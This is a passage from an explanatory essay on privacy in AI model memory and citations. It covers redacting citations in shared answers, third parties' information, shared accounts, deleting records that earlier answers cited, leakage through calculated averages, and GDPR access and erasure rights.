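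Another option is to replace the text of each record with a label, such as "email, June 2" or "correction, March 3". The user could still see what kind of evidence exists and how old it is, but couldn't check whether the email gives 15:00. The label has to be vague, since "email from the clinic" would reveal the most sensitive part.

ChatGPT removes its source list when a user shares an answer. Removing citations protects the records but prevents the recipient from checking the answer. It also does little to protect privacy if the answer itself repeats private details. For example, "That allows 36 minutes for the drive to your clinic appointment" reveals the appointment with or without citations. The assistant should therefore offer a shorter version for sharing and show the user exactly what the recipient will see. The user's own copy can keep its citations.

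### Information about other people

A user's records also contain information about people who never agreed to have it stored. Xu, Ding and colleagues (*What should AI forget?*, 2026) collected 179 cases in which US users wanted an AI to forget something they had shared. They sorted the information into 15 categories, one of which was private information about family, household members and others close to the user.

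The strictest design would never cite or mention information about other people, but this can hide the reason for a number. Suppose the user's slowest trip to the clinic took 43 minutes because they gave a neighbor a lift to a hospital. If the assistant hid everything about the neighbor, the user might not remember why that trip was slow and so might leave it in the average. The assistant could instead say "43 minutes, including a detour", which explains the number without exposing the neighbor.

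Complete silence is also stricter than necessary when the user is alone, because reminding users of what a friend told them reveals nothing new. The friend's privacy is at risk when somebody else is watching or when the assistant passes the information on. Under Liu's rule, the audience for the conversation with the friend would be the user and the friend, so the assistant would not show the record in a chat with anyone else.

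If two people use the same account, the assistant can't tell which of them is asking, so it could show one person's stored evidence to the other. Monteiro and colleagues found that some conclusions about their participants came from messages someone else wrote on a shared account. Xu and colleagues list friends and others who gain access to a user's account among the risks of memory.

Their own solution, FENCE, keeps sensitive information out of memory. Users select categories to protect, and the software excludes any conversation that contains information in those categories. By default, it also deletes the conversation after 24 hours. The assistant can use the information during the conversation but can't cite it later. Because FENCE excludes whole conversations, it can also lose harmless facts. If the user corrected the parking allowance and asked about a relative's diagnosis in the same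 conversation, FENCE would exclude the correction too.

### Deleting a record that answers have cited

When a user deletes the clinic's email, the assistant should remove citations to it, as REMORA does, and any quotes from it in old answers. The user can then no longer check those answers. A user who later wonders why they left at 14:14 would find the time but not the appointment. A note such as "You deleted this source on June 20" would at least explain the gap. Only the owner should see the note, because it reveals that the source existed.

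Calculated values can reveal deleted data. The four trips average 36 minutes, so they total about 144 minutes. After the user deletes the slowest trip, the other three average about 34 minutes and total about 102. Anyone who has both answers can subtract the totals and get 42 minutes, which is within a minute of the deleted value. To prevent this, the assistant would also have to remove the old average, which would remove the explanation of an earlier departure time.

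Some users doubt that deletion works. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues suspected that deleted memories stay in the company's database, and some respondents to Xu and colleagues' survey wondered whether the information was really gone. Jarin and colleagues found good reason for this doubt when they deleted everything they could and all five assistants still revealed some of the details, including ones about health and self-harm.

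Removing a citation while the assistant still uses the information would be even worse, because the user would lose the clearest sign that the deletion had failed. The software should remove the citation only once the record, its copies and anything calculated from it are gone. Until then, it could mark the source as "deletion in progress".

### Rights under EU law

The GDPR gives people rights over the personal data a company holds about them, whether or not an assistant cites it. Under Article 15, they can ask for a copy of the data and find out why it is used and who has received it. If the data came from someone else, the company must also provide any available information about the source. Article 16 gives them the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.

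Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data, or when the person withdraws consent and there is no other legal basis for keeping it. Exceptions include data needed for legal claims. Under Article 19, if the company corrects or erases data, it must also tell those it has shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

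These rights can cover what an assistant infers about a user as well as what the user tells it. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person. A user could therefore ask for a copy of a stored guess about their health, even if they never mentioned their health to the assistant.

None of these articles requires an assistant to cite its records under each answer. Citations also can't replace an access request, because they leave out stored data that the assistant didn't use for the answer. The copy that a company provides in response to a request, however, need not show which record led to which answer.

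Other people in the user's records may have these rights too. A friend whose words the assistant stored could ask the company for a copy. Under Article 15, a copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others, so the company might have to remove the user's private details before sending it.
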